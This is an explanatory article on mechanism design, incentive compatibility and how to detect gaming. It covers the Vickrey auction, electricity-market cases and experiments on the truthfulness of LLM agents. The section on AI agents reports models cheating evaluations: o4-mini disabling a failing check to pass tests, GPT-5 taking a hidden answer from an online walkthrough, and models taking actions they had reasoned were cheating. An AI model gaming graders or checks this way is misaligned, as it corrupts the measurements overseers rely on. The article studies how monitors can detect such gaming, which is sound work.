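# Detecting when AI agents game a mechanism, and how incentive-compatible designs are exploited

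## Mechanisms and the promise of incentive compatibility

A mechanism is a set of rules that turns what participants report or do into outcomes, payments or rewards. Examples include auctions, elections, school grading schemes and the formula that scores an AI model during training. The designer writes the rules and the operator runs them, though one party often does both. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies such rules. Designers start from a desired result and look for rules under which self-interested people will bring it about, whereas game theorists usually take the rules as given and predict how people will play.

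Designing a mechanism is difficult because participants have private information, which the designer lacks, such as the most a buyer would pay. The designer has to ask for it, and participants may lie. *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), from the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, traces the field to the economist Leonid Hurwicz, who in 1960 described a mechanism as a communication system in which participants send messages and a preset rule assigns an outcome to every possible collection of messages. A message about one's private information is a report. The outcome rule determines who gets what, and the payment is what each participant hands over or receives. In 1972 Hurwicz added incentive compatibility. A mechanism is incentive-compatible if, under stated assumptions, each participant does best by reporting truthfully.

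Many rules that look fair are not incentive compatible. Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, gives an example with one seller and one buyer. The object is worth either $0 or $80 to the seller and either $20 or $100 to the buyer, all with even odds, and each trader knows only their own value. A mediator asks both for their values and, if the buyer's is higher, has them trade at the midpoint. If a seller whose true value is $0 reports it honestly, the price is $10 half the time and $50 the other half, so she expects to gain $30. If she claims $80, she can't sell to the $20 buyer but gets $90 from the $100 buyer, so she expects to gain $45 and has an incentive to lie.

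### The second-price auction

In *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (1961), the economist William Vickrey proposed an auction in which bidders gain nothing by lying. Everyone submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid.

Suppose three bidders value an item at 10, 7 and 4 and bid those amounts. The bidder at 10 wins, pays 7 and gains 3. The table shows each bidder's payoff from a truthful bid and from a false bid that changes the result.

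| True value | Highest rival bid | Truthful bid | A false bid that changes the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | Wins, pays 7, gains 3 | Below 7: loses the item, gains 0 |
| 7 | 10 | Loses the item, gains 0 | Above 10: wins, pays 10, is 3 worse off |
| 4 | 10 | Loses the item, gains 0 | Above 10: wins, pays 10, is 6 worse off |

Every other false bid leaves the bidder exactly where the truth would have. The winner could bid 8 or 50 and still pay 7.

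The same argument holds for any values and bids. If the highest rival bid is *p*, a bidder's own bid determines only whether they win, and if they win they pay *p* regardless of what they bid. They want to win when their value is above *p* and lose when it is below, and bidding their true value achieves both without their knowing *p*.

In an ordinary sealed auction, the winner pays their own bid. The bidder who values the item at 10 gains nothing by bidding honestly and would rather bid just over 7, but doesn't know that 7 is the bid to beat. Vickrey calculated that when all *N* bidders draw their values evenly from the same range starting at zero, each should bid (*N* − 1)/*N* of their value, which is two thirds with three bidders. So a bidder has to know how many rivals there are and guess what they think. Vickrey considered relief from this guesswork one of the main advantages of the second-price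 rule. Scientific American's *How Honesty Won This Economist a Nobel Prize* credits the rule with inspiring auctions that power e-commerce.

The same approach works for shared projects. In the early 1970s, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves showed how to get people to report honestly what a bridge is worth to them. The town builds the bridge if the reported values add up to more than the cost, and each resident then pays the cost minus what everyone else reported. Suppose the bridge costs 100 and three residents value it at 50, 40 and 30. The town builds it, and they pay 30, 20 and 10. As in the auction, a resident's own report affects whether the bridge is built but not what they pay for it. The payments total only 60, so the other 40 has to come from another source. Economists call the general scheme, which also covers auctions of many items, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism.

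### Strategyproofness and its weaker form

The second-price auction is strategyproof, the strong form of incentive-compatible. Write *v*ᵢ for participant *i*'s true private information, *r*ᵢ for any other report *i* could make, and *r*₋ᵢ for the reports of everyone else. Let *u*ᵢ be *i*'s utility, which in an auction is the true value of whatever *i* wins minus the payment. A mechanism is strategyproof if, for every participant, every true value and every alternative report,

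*u*ᵢ(*v*ᵢ, *r*₋ᵢ) ≥ *u*ᵢ(*r*ᵢ, *r*₋ᵢ) for every possible *r*₋ᵢ.

The last few words carry most of the weight. Truth has to be a best choice even when the others lie or blunder.

The "≥" also matters, because it allows ties. Rothkopf (2007), in *Thirteen Reasons Why the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Process Is Not Practical*, gives the example of a bidder whose value lies anywhere from 0 to 10, facing a truthful rival whose value lies anywhere from 5 to 10. When her value is under 5, she is sure to lose, so she loses nothing by not bidding. But if she stays out in those cases, the seller's expected revenue falls from 4.58 to 3.33. Participants in a strategyproof mechanism may therefore not report their values, even though truthful reporting never leaves them worse off.

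The weaker form asks only that truth be best, on average, for a participant who expects everyone else to be truthful:

E[*u*ᵢ(*v*ᵢ, *v*₋ᵢ)] ≥ E[*u*ᵢ(*r*ᵢ, *v*₋ᵢ)],

where E is the average over what *i* believes about the others' true information. (Usage varies. The Academy's account gives Hurwicz's "incentive-compatible" the strong meaning, while Myerson uses the word for the weaker one.)

Myerson's repaired version of the split-the-difference sale has this weaker property. Two eager traders, a $0 seller and a $100 buyer, still trade at $50. When only one of them is eager, they trade with probability 5/6, at $20 if the eager one is the seller and at $80 if it is the buyer. A $0 seller now expects $33.33 whether she reports honestly or claims $80, so she has no reason to lie. However, one time in twelve, a sale that would have benefited both traders falls through. The seller also regains a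 reason to lie if she finds out that the buyer has reported $100, because honesty then brings her $50 while claiming $80 brings an expected $66.67. In a second-price auction, a bidder who has seen every rival bid still can't do better than bidding truthfully.

Designers settle for the weaker form of incentive compatibility mostly because it makes more things possible. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes a 1979 mechanism by Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet that funds a shared project efficiently with payments that balance, which the Clarke–Groves scheme in general can't do. However, some people would rather not take part in the 1979 mechanism once they know their own value.

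Two general results mark out what a designer can hope for. The revelation principle holds that any result participants reach in equilibrium under any mechanism, however much lying goes on there, is also the result of some incentive-compatible mechanism in which they report truthfully. The proof imagines a mediator who takes honest reports, works out the lie each person would have told under the old rules, and tells it for them. Nobody gains by lying to such a mediator. (The new mechanism may have other, worse equilibria as well, and the principle gives no assurance that participants will avoid them.)

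The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem limits which voting rules can be incentive compatible. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and Mark Satterthwaite two years later proved that if a voting rule does not use chance and can produce three or more outcomes, then either one voter always dictates the outcome or some voter can sometimes gain by misreporting. The theorem does not rule out the second-price auction, which covers a much narrower range of preferences because the designer already knows that every bidder would rather pay less.

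### What the promise assumes

These guarantees are theorems, so they apply only when their assumptions hold. The claim that honesty is the best policy depends on at least six assumptions, each of which can fail.

- Each participant has one identity. The inequality above compares one report with another. It is silent about a participant who sends in three reports under three names, as a bidder with false-name bids does.
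- Participants make no side agreements. Strategyproofness considers one person deviating alone, so it offers no protection against a ring of bidders who agree to hold the price down. Vickrey made his own argument conditional on the absence of collusion.
- Participants have no stakes outside the mechanism. Utility covers the item and the payment and nothing else.
- The operator follows the rules. An operator holding sealed bids of 10 and 7 can tell the winner that the runner-up bid 9. Akbarpour and Li (2020), in *Credible Auctions*, point out that the standard theory simply takes the auctioneer's good conduct for granted.
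- The metric tracks welfare. The metric is what the mechanism measures and rewards, and welfare is the value the designer wants.
- Participants respond to incentives. They understand the rules well enough to see where their interest lies, and they are able to act on it.

Economists already know about these problems. In *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, Ausubel and Milgrom list collusion and the use of multiple identities among the weaknesses of the VCG mechanism, and they call practical applications of Vickrey's design "rare at best". *Shill-Proof Auctions* (2024) notes that much of auction theory nonetheless uses careful design to secure truthful bidding but relies on enforcement outside the model to deal with collusion and dishonest sellers.

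Outside stakes can spoil an auction even when nobody breaks a rule. Rothkopf imagines a government awarding a construction contract to the lowest bidder at the second-lowest price. A firm bids its true cost of $100 million, the next bid is $150 million, and the agency opens the bids in public. The firm should make $50 million, but it still has to bargain with unions, banks and licensing boards, which all now know it has that much to spare. It would have done better to bid above its cost. A series of auctions raises a similar problem. In an example Rothkopf takes from Adam Juda, a buyer who mixes concrete needs one ton of sand by Wednesday and values it at $1,000, and a supplier auctions a ton on Monday and another on Tuesday. Each auction is strategyproof on its own, but if she expects sand to sell for $600 on Tuesday, she should bid less than $1,000 on Monday.

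Bidders may also be unable to report their true values. Rothkopf once advised a bidder who valued a spectrum license at $85 million but could raise only $65 million, and so could not bid truthfully. He also cites work by Kate Larson and Tuomas Sandholm on bidders who must spend effort to discover their own values. In one of their models, even under Vickrey's rule, no reasonable strategy is best regardless of what other bidders do.

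Honest participants can't make up for a bad metric. In a simple auction, the gap between the metric and welfare is small, because the designer wants the item to go to whoever values it most, and the bids measure how much each bidder values it. The gap is wider when a school wants pupils to learn but pays teachers for test scores. A teacher who drills pupils on last year's questions is honest and responds to the incentive exactly as the theory predicts, but the pupils may learn less.

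### AI agents, scores and checks

An AI agent is a program that pursues a task by choosing its own actions, such as placing bids, setting prices, or writing and running code. Most current agents run on a large language model, a neural network that developers train first to predict text, using a large amount of writing, and then to follow instructions and use tools. Much of this later training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader (a program, another model or a person) gives the attempt a number called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-reward behavior more likely.

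AI agents meet mechanisms in two places. They take part in markets and networks whose rules economists designed with people in mind, although the computer scientist Noam Nisan, in a textbook chapter on mechanism design, already expected "hyper-rationally designed software" to handle such platforms. Their training is also a mechanism, in which the model is the participant and the grader determines its reward. Unlike a bidder, who responds to incentives because she wants the money, a model need not want anything, because training strengthens whatever conduct was rewarded, even if the grader rewarded it by mistake. Gaming, which means raising one's reward through the rules in a way that defeats their purpose, can thus arise in a model without any plan to cheat.

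Systems that pay for work come in two broad types. In a reward-based system, pay depends on a score, as when a grader marks an answer from 0 to 10 and the agent earns in proportion. In a verification-based system, the agent earns pay only if its work passes a check, such as code passing its tests or a final answer matching the known one. Training a model on mathematics problems with known answers is verification-based, even though developers call the resulting 1 or 0 a "reward".

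Agents game scores and pass/fail checks in different ways. A score can always go higher, so an agent has a reason to work on whatever raises it. If an hour of verifying facts adds one point and an hour of polishing the tone adds two, the agent will polish the tone. A check gives no extra reward for exceeding the passing standard, so the agent has a reason to pass with as little effort as possible. Suppose a pass earns a reward of 10, honest work takes effort worth 4 and always passes, and faking takes effort worth 1 and passes with probability *q*. Honest work nets 6 and faking nets 10*q* − 1 on average, so the agent does better by faking once *q* exceeds 0.7.

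On those figures, a check that lets through three fakes in ten makes faking less profitable than doing the work if the agent has only one attempt. But software can make attempts very cheaply. If each fake costs 0.1 and the agent may make five independent attempts, at least one fake gets through about 83 percent of the time. Faking then nets at least 7.8, compared with 6 for doing the work.

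## What counts as gaming a mechanism

Gaming a mechanism means using its rules to increase one's reward in a way that defeats their purpose. Suppose a company wants its customers' problems solved and pays support agents, human or AI, $1 for every request they close. An agent who splits one complaint into three requests and closes them all earns $3 instead of $1, without breaking any rules or helping the customer any more. The table compares gaming with three other kinds of conduct.

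| Conduct | Example | Why it is or isn't gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming | Splits one complaint into three requests | Pay rises within the rules, but customers gain nothing |
| Honest error | Closes a request, wrongly believing that the fix worked | The agent isn't responding to the reward |
| Expected strategy | Works late on Mondays, when most requests arrive | Pay rises because more customers get help |
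| Rule-breaking | Logs in to the payroll system and changes the count | The agent goes around the rules instead of through them |

Honest error is the hardest to tell apart from gaming, because a request closed too early earns the agent a dollar whatever the reason. The difference shows over many requests, because an agent making honest mistakes will also leave some solved requests open, which costs it money, while an agent gaming the rule makes mostly mistakes that earn it money. This test doesn't depend on intent, so it also works for a model that learned in training to close requests early and never planned to cheat.

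### Two definitions

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests AI models for the US government. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by CAISI staff members Hamin and Edelman, defines cheating as exploiting "a gap between what an evaluation task is intended to measure" and how the evaluator implemented it, in a way that invalidates the measurement. The paper divides cheating into two kinds. In grader gaming, a model earns a high score from an automatic grader without doing the intended task. For example, when CAISI asked OpenAI's o4-mini to fix a bug that made a check in some software fail, the model passed the tests by disabling the check. In solution contamination, a model gets hold of the answer. For example, GPT-5 was supposed to find a secret string by hacking a practice system, but it found the string in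 an online walkthrough.

The evaluator's intent determines whether something is cheating. In NIST's *Background* to this work, CAISI explains that a model can cheat without breaking an explicit rule or understanding that its solution was unwelcome. Either way, a score that comes from a loophole misleads whoever relies on it and puts models that stuck to the task at a disadvantage.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) pays more attention to the rules. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as taking a shortcut that is outside the task's scope or that the rules explicitly forbid. This definition and CAISI's can lead to different verdicts when the instructions are incomplete. In one CAISI security test, a model had to make a server unresponsive by exploiting a specific known flaw, but GPT-4o flooded the server with random data instead. CAISI's *Practices for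 detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* acknowledges that the instructions had not told models to use that flaw. The flooding was cheating by CAISI's definition, but whether it was cheating by AISI's depends on how one reads the task's scope. CAISI has since added the missing rule, so the same flooding would now also break an explicit rule.

CAISI also found that one of its rules was too broad. It had told models not to look up any additional information about the flaw, but it considered reading the target software's source code legitimate. A model that read the code would have broken the rule while serving its purpose. Breaking a rule is therefore different from defeating its purpose, and CAISI uses "cheating" to cover both gaming and rule violations that spoil the measurement.

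Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning*, offer a definition that uses numbers. In federated learning, several parties, called clients, train one model together without pooling their data. A server sends out the current model, each client trains it on its own data and returns an update, and the server combines the updates and scores the result. The metric *M* might be accuracy on a test set, and welfare *W* accuracy on the people who will use the model. Write Δ*M* and Δ*W* for the changes that follow when one client changes its behavior and the others don't. The client is gaming the metric if

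Δ*M* > 0 and Δ*W* ≤ 0,

and "strongly" gaming it if Δ*W* is below zero.

This definition lets an investigator measure how bad a case is, which CAISI's definition does not, but applying it requires a way to measure welfare. CAISI's definition requires only a judgment about what a test was for. Neither definition requires intent. Kim and colleagues' inequality even covers a client that trains on the test data by accident, so an investigator has to rule out honest error separately.

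### Manipulability and the price of gaming

From these quantities, Kim and colleagues build two indices. Manipulability describes how far a client could move the metric without a matching improvement in welfare. It is the largest value, over all clients and all the changes each could make, of

max(Δ*M*, 0) / (max(Δ*W*, 0) + ε),

where ε is a small positive constant that prevents division by zero.

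In a hypothetical case, five hospitals jointly train a model to detect pneumonia in chest scans. The metric is the percentage of scans in a public test set that the model classifies correctly, and welfare is the same percentage for future patients' scans. Both start at 80, and ε is 0.1. One hospital considers three changes.

| Change by one hospital | Δ*M* | Δ*W* | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels more of its own scans | +4 | +4 | 4 / 4.1 ≈ 0.98 |
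| Adds only scans that resemble the public test | +5 | +1 | 5 / 1.1 ≈ 4.5 |
| Trains on the public test itself | +6 | −3 | 6 / 0.1 = 60 |

Manipulability is the largest ratio, 60. Only the third change meets the definition of gaming, but the second also has a high ratio because most of its gain in score reflects no real improvement.

The figure of 60 depends on the choice of ε but not on the size of the harm. Kim and colleagues' introduction describes the index as metric gained per unit of welfare lost, which would give 6/3 = 2, but their formula divides by welfare *gained*. For any change that harms welfare, the formula therefore divides the metric gain by ε alone, and with ε at 0.01 the result would be 600. If training on the test lowered welfare by 30 points instead of 3, the formula would still give 60, while the version in the introduction would give 0.2, a lower figure for a more harmful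 act. Kim and colleagues treat a manipulability of zero as a sign that metric and welfare are aligned, but the formula gives zero only if no client can raise the metric at all, even by honest work. When metric and welfare share a scale and always move together, the index is just under 1.

The second index, the price of gaming, measures the damage:

(*W* when everyone behaves as intended − *W* when some participants game) / *W* when everyone behaves as intended.

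Suppose that if all five hospitals label more scans, the model is right about 90 percent of future patients. If three do so and two train on the public test, it is right about 81 percent, although its test score is 95. The price of gaming, meaning the fraction of welfare lost to it, is (90 − 81)/90 = 0.1. That fraction depends on what level of accuracy counts as zero welfare. If guessing gets half of the scans right and welfare is measured as the improvement over guessing, the price is (40 − 31)/40, or about 0.23.

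In theory, the price of gaming compares the best honest outcome with an equilibrium in which participants may game, but Kim and colleagues estimate it by making a fixed share of simulated clients game. When 30 percent of clients did so, welfare fell from about 0.95 to 0.33, a price of about 0.66. The metric also fell, to 0.36, so an operator who watched only the metric would have noticed a serious problem, although Kim and colleagues describe it as still looking healthy. A small gap between metric and welfare does not prove that gaming is doing little damage. Reducing the weight of the public test from 100 to 20 percent narrowed the gap from about 0.06 to 0.01, yet the price of gaming rose from 0.64 to 0.68, partly because fewer clients took part.

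### Three hard cases

**Bidding below value.** In a first-price auction, where the winner pays their own bid, three bidders with values of 10, 7 and 4 would bid about 6.67, 4.67 and 2.67 by Vickrey's formula. They misstate their values to save money, but this is ordinary strategy, because the designer expects it and the item still goes to the bidder who values it most. If the three instead agree to bid 2, 1 and 1, the same bidder still wins. The agreement counts as gaming only because the auction is also supposed to make bidders compete on price. Someone who described its purpose only as "finding the highest-value buyer" would have no grounds for objecting.

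**Learning only what is on the exam.** A course has twenty topics, the exam covers five, and a student has time to learn five. She can expect a mark of 25 percent if she picks her topics at random, but 100 percent if she works out from past papers which five will come up. She knows five topics either way, so the metric rises by 75 points while welfare stays the same, which is gaming by Kim and colleagues' definition. That verdict depends on the baseline, because compared with not studying at all, the same revision raises both her mark and her knowledge, and so isn't gaming. Her choice of topics also damages the measurement, as CAISI's definition describes, because an employer will take a mark of 100 to mean that she knows the whole course. If the teacher had announced the five topics because they were the ones that mattered, studying only those would serve the exam's purpose.

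**JPMorgan's electricity bids.** In 2010 a subsidiary of the bank JPMorgan Chase controlled two old gas-fired power plants in California that were too expensive to run at a profit. The California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs the state's wholesale electricity market, buys most power a day ahead and adjusts in real time. If it schedules a plant and the market price doesn't cover the plant's bid, it makes up the difference with a "make-whole" payment. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013), from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, describes how the subsidiary used this rule:

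1. It bid about $90 per megawatt-hour for each plant's minimum output. That was twice the estimated cost, the most the rules allowed, at a time when market prices averaged $30 to $35.
2. For output above the minimum it bid −$30, the lowest price allowed, which amounted to offering to pay the operator to take the power. The low bids brought down the average, and the operator's software scheduled the plants.
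3. In real time it bid slightly above the market price for the extra output. The operator often responded by turning the plants down to their minimum, and the subsidiary bought back the power it had sold.
4. It collected its $90 for the minimum output, plus market revenue for the same power.

On September 22, 2010, one plant earned $71,962 in the market and cost $106,567 to run. A make-whole payment of $159,987 turned that loss into a $125,382 profit. FERC's enforcement staff examined twelve such strategies and concluded that the bids only appeared economic to the software and that the subsidiary meant to trigger payments designed for plants that had bid in good faith. In the 2013 settlement, the subsidiary agreed to pay a $285 million penalty and give up $125 million in profits. It admitted the facts but neither admitted nor denied the violations, so no court tested the staff's conclusions.

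The California bids fit the definition of gaming closely. The market's bidding rules allowed each price, but together the prices defeated the purpose of the payment. In Michigan, the subsidiary broke the rules outright. It told the operator that a plant with a minimum run time of four hours had to run for twenty, which its own compliance staff wrote was a violation of the operator's rules.

### Is gaming only the designer's fault?

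Many people feel that a participant who follows the written rules has done nothing wrong. The argument for this view has the following steps.

1. The designer chooses the rules and is responsible for the incentives they create.
2. The designer expects participants to pursue their own interests within the rules.
3. Participants can't reliably tell a flaw in the rules from an intended feature.
4. Nobody should be punished for something that no rule forbade in advance.
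5. So a participant who follows the written rules does nothing wrong, and any harm is the designer's fault.

Hogan (2014), in *Electricity Market Design Flaws and Market Manipulation*, defended the trading firm Powhatan on largely these grounds. PJM, another US grid operator, collected more money for power lost in transmission than the losses cost, and shared the surplus partly according to how much each participant traded. Powhatan made pairs of trades that canceled each other out but still earned a share. FERC had warned in 2008 that such a rule would encourage people to trade just to collect the surplus, but it approved one in 2009. Hogan called the result "a failure of the market designer" and of FERC. The first premise is hard to reject in that case. In other cases, it shows only that the designer is partly to blame, and the participant can be too.

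Hogan bases the second premise on economic theory, in which participants who maximize their own profits produce an efficient market and nobody has to pass up a profitable trade. But that result holds only when the rules are sound. The theory predicts that people will exploit a bad rule, but it doesn't show that they should be allowed to. Hogan accepts that, ideally, regulators would prohibit conduct that breaks the rules and exploits flaws.

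His best support for the third premise is a tax credit that US wind farms receive for each unit of power they generate. The credit can make it profitable for them to offer power at negative prices. A market designer may see this as a flaw, but an owner would naturally treat the credit as a policy to respond to. Other participants know they have found a mistake. Bracewell's *FERC Issues Settlement Order Reaffirming “Gaming” Prohibition in Power Markets* describes a California plant, High Desert, that in 2016 received a payment it shouldn't have and asked the grid operator why. The operator blamed its software. High Desert then raised its offers to just under the $250 cap, while market prices ranged from $0 to $40, and claimed the difference. It settled for a $390,000 penalty and repaid $176,000 plus interest, although nobody accused it of sending false signals or trying to move prices.

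AI agents may be better able to rely on the third premise than High Desert was. When AISI asked models about actions it had classed as cheating, the models often described them as allowed. AISI thinks this may sometimes reflect genuine misunderstanding. In other cases, a model considered in its written reasoning whether an action would be cheating and then took it.

The fourth premise raises the problem of fair notice. FERC's general rule against manipulation gives participants some warning. FERC applies it even to bids that break no specific market rule, reasoning that no list of forbidden acts could ever be complete. Hogan replies that a ban this vague can cover everything or nothing, depending on who enforces it. Market operators have struggled with this too. CAISO's *ISO Market Monitoring & Information Protocol* (2000) defined gaming as "taking unfair advantage of the rules" to the detriment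 of efficiency and consumers, and provided for dispute resolution when participants disagreed about whether a practice was gaming or "legitimate aggressive competition". CAISO (2011) reported that FERC later required it to limit its own penalties to objectively defined violations.

The argument therefore works well for Powhatan, where the regulator foresaw the incentive and accepted it, but badly for High Desert, which knew it was collecting on an error.

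Even when the designer is entirely to blame, the operator has to find the gaming to fix the rules. JPMorgan's bids prompted grid operators to request five rule changes, four of them as emergencies. California's market monitor now has separate procedures for reporting design flaws and suspected violations. Its terms, as set out in CAISO (2017), require it to limit who is told about a flaw if wider knowledge could lead to exploitation.

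To detect gaming, a monitor needs a statement of what the rules are for. A monitor that only compared JPMorgan's $90 and −$30 bids with the price limits would have found nothing wrong. CAISI had a similar problem when it used AI models to search its test records for cheating. The models raised many false alarms about unintended solutions, but CAISI found them much more reliable once it told them the intended solution. The purpose of the make-whole payment might be stated as "to protect plants from occasional losses when they bid to earn a profit in the market". A monitor can check the plants' accounts against that purpose. In the months they used the strategy, JPMorgan's two plants lost $7.6 million at market prices and collected $34.6 million in make-whole payments.

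## Whether AI agents tell the truth when truth pays

To recognize gaming, a monitor also has to know how an agent behaves when it has nothing to gain from a false report. Strategyproof mechanisms are a good way to test this, because an agent acting alone can never gain by misreporting in them. If agents often misreport anyway, a false report is weak evidence of gaming.

### Matching markets

Some mechanisms assign people to places without prices, as when a city assigns students to schools. Each student submits a ranking of the schools, each school has a priority order over students, and a student can lie by submitting a false ranking.

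Suppose schools X, Y and Z have one seat each. Ann and Ben prefer X, then Y, then Z, while Cat prefers Y, then Z, then X. School X ranks Ben first and Ann second, and Y ranks Ann first and Cat second. Five mechanisms could assign the seats.

- In the Boston mechanism, each round of admissions is final. If everyone is honest, X takes Ben and Y takes Cat in the first round, so Ann ends up at Z. She would have got into Y by ranking it first.
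- In deferred acceptance, schools hold applicants only tentatively. When X rejects Ann, she applies to Y, which drops Cat in her favor. Ann gets Y without lying, and the mechanism is strategyproof for students.
- In top trading cycles, each student points to a favorite school and each school points to its top-priority student. Whenever the pointers form a loop, the students in it get the schools they point to, so two students who each have priority at the other's favorite can swap. This is also strategyproof.
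- Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance starts with ordinary deferred acceptance, then looks for students who held a seat long enough to cause a rejection but ended up elsewhere. It strikes that school from their lists and runs again, which can help others at no cost to them. It isn't strategyproof, because a student can sometimes gain by misreporting.
- In random serial dictatorship, students take turns in a random order and each gets their favorite remaining school. This is strategyproof and much the simplest.

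*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) tested all five mechanisms on agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.2 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. In each market, five agents ranked five places with one opening each. The researchers told every agent its true ranking, everyone else's preferences and the rules, but not which strategy was best. Full information makes manipulation as easy as possible. They used five sets of preferences and three settings (jobs, high schools and nurseries) and ran each combination 100 times. A ranking counted as truthful only if it matched the true one exactly.

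| Mechanism | Strategyproof? | Truthful AI agents | Truthful human subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random serial dictatorship | Yes | 99–100% | 40–60% |
| Deferred acceptance | Yes | 95% | About 55% |
| Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance | No | 87% | About 70% |
| Top trading cycles | Yes | Mostly 70–90% with Gemini | 56–96% |
| Boston | No | Lowest of the five | Many misreport |

The figures for the two kinds of deferred acceptance are the most comparable, because they use preferences and instructions from a human experiment by Claudia Cerrone, Yoan Hermstrüwer and Onur Kesten. The other human figures come from experiments with different instructions. (The appendix prints the efficiency-adjusted rules as the prompt for ordinary deferred acceptance. This is probably a misprint, since identical prompts would hardly have produced such consistently different rates.)

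The AI agents were more truthful than people under both the strategyproof version of deferred acceptance and the efficiency-adjusted version, which sometimes rewards lying. Hoshino and colleagues had expected the agents to exploit the efficiency-adjusted version more than people do. The agents were more truthful under the strategyproof version than under the efficiency-adjusted one, while people showed the opposite pattern.

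However, strategyproofness didn't always predict honesty. Gemini was usually less truthful under top trading cycles, where lying never helps an agent, than under efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance, where it sometimes does. GPT-5.2 usually showed the opposite pattern. GPT-5.2 was also less truthful when the market was for jobs than when it was for schools or nurseries, although the rules and preferences were the same. Hoshino and colleagues suggest that agents may have failed to follow the more complicated rules or reasoned too much about strategy. Because no agent acting alone can gain from a false ranking under top trading cycles, a monitor that treated Gemini's false rankings there as successful manipulation would always have been wrong.

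The high rates may partly reflect the models' training data. Some agents named the mechanism or its best strategy in their written reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither. They might do worse with a mechanism that economists haven't written about.

### Exact and inexact bids

Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, ran 30 second-price auctions with each of two Meta models. Each auction had three bidders, whose values were, for example, 40, 65 and 90. With Llama 4 Scout, the winner bid its exact value every time. With the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the winner did so only once, and the winning bids ranged from 75 to 100. In all 60 auctions, the item went to the bidder who valued it most.

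Albayaydh and Zhao conclude that a mechanism's guarantee of honesty doesn't automatically carry over to AI agents. But these results don't contradict the guarantee, which is only that honesty never leaves a bidder worse off than misreporting would. If the runner-up bid 65, the winner paid 65 whether it bid 75, 90 or 100, so it gained nothing from an inexact bid and wasn't manipulating the auction. The paper defines a violation as a misreport that changes the outcome in the agent's favor, and a bidder acting alone can't achieve that in this auction.

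An inexact bid can still make the bidder lose the item or overpay, and a losing bid can change what the winner pays. If the runner-up bids 50 instead of 65, the winner pays 15 less. One such bid may be a mistake, but a long run of them could be deliberate help for a partner.

### Mistake or strategy

Suppose a bidder in a three-bidder second-price auction values the item at 30 and bids 20. That bid could have at least four causes.

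| Cause | Why it bids 20 | What should bring the bid back to 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstanding | It thinks winners pay their own bids | An explanation of why its bid doesn't set its price |
| Prompt wording | A phrase suggests a different kind of auction | The same rule in other words |
| Distrust | It suspects that the operator will invent a rival bid of 29 | Proof that the rival bids are real |
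| Strategy | It is keeping the price down for a partner | An end to its share of the partner's gain |

Only the last of these is gaming. The monitor may also have misread the bid. Albayaydh and Zhao's software initially recorded the first number in each reply as the bid, when it should have recorded the last, and this made Llama 4 Scout look less truthful than it was.

An agent that is exploiting the payment rule should bid differently when the rule changes. Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) tested this in *Engineering Simplicity* on several models, including GPT-4o. They chose these models partly because the models still made enough errors to study. GPT-4o bid between 82 and 88 percent of its value on average, whether the winner paid the highest, second-highest or third-highest bid. In second-price auctions, the models' most common written plan was to bid a little below value to keep a profit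 margin. That makes sense when winners pay their own bids, but the models carried the habit over to auctions where winners pay the second-highest bid.

An agent that lies on purpose and already understands the rule has no reason to stop when someone explains it. Zhu and colleagues told four models that a bid determines whether they win but not what they pay, and the average error in their bids fell from $3.20 to $1.95, with values ranging from $0 to $49. When the models were told that a rejection in deferred acceptance only sends a student on to the next choice, the share of school pairs they ranked in the wrong order fell from 4.2 to 0.2 percent. These results suggest that the models misreported because they misunderstood the rules, although the auction result narrowly misses statistical significance after correction for all twenty prompts in the study.

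Asking the models to predict what other bidders would do raised the average error from $3.16 to $3.93. A bidder who understood the second-price rule would know that such predictions don't matter.

The models' written plans were a poor guide to whether an explanation had worked. None of the 600 plans written after the helpful auction explanation repeated its point. When another prompt told the models to consider the worst case, their plans mentioned worst cases often, but the prompt had no clear effect on their bids.

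**Rewording the rule.** Newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5, bid almost exactly their values, with an average error of $0.03. Zhu and colleagues then described the same payment as a "price to win" set by the other bids. GPT-5 didn't change, but Claude Sonnet 5 went from bidding exactly its value to an average error of $8.70. In many of its plans, Claude correctly derived the best bid for a first-price auction instead. A monitor with access only to the bids would have seen a capable model suddenly bidding far below its value, as a member of a bidding ring might.

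One way to test whether an agent lies for gain is to change the setup so that the lie no longer helps. In the Boston example, Ann gains by ranking Y first. If X ranked her above Ben, the truth would get her into X and the lie would leave her at Y. An agent that lies for gain should then switch to the truth, while one that always puts a safe choice first will still rank Y first. Multiplying all the values in an auction by ten is a weaker test, because it increases both the gain from a lie and the loss from a mistake.

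*Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* (2026) describes an experiment that gave six small models between 0 and 768 tokens (words or pieces of words) to reason before bidding in first-price auctions. Their reasoning was then searched for the point where bids went wrong. The method would also work with other mechanisms. As the token limit rises, mistakes should become rarer, but strategic lies may become more common because an agent has to work out that lying is profitable.

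Honest mistakes can lean in one direction. Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, found that people tend to bid above their values in second-price auctions, while most of the AI models that erred bid below. Low bids look like an attempt to save money, but in this auction they don't lower the bidder's own price. A monitor therefore has to check whether the errors tend to increase the bidder's profit, not just whether they all go the same way.

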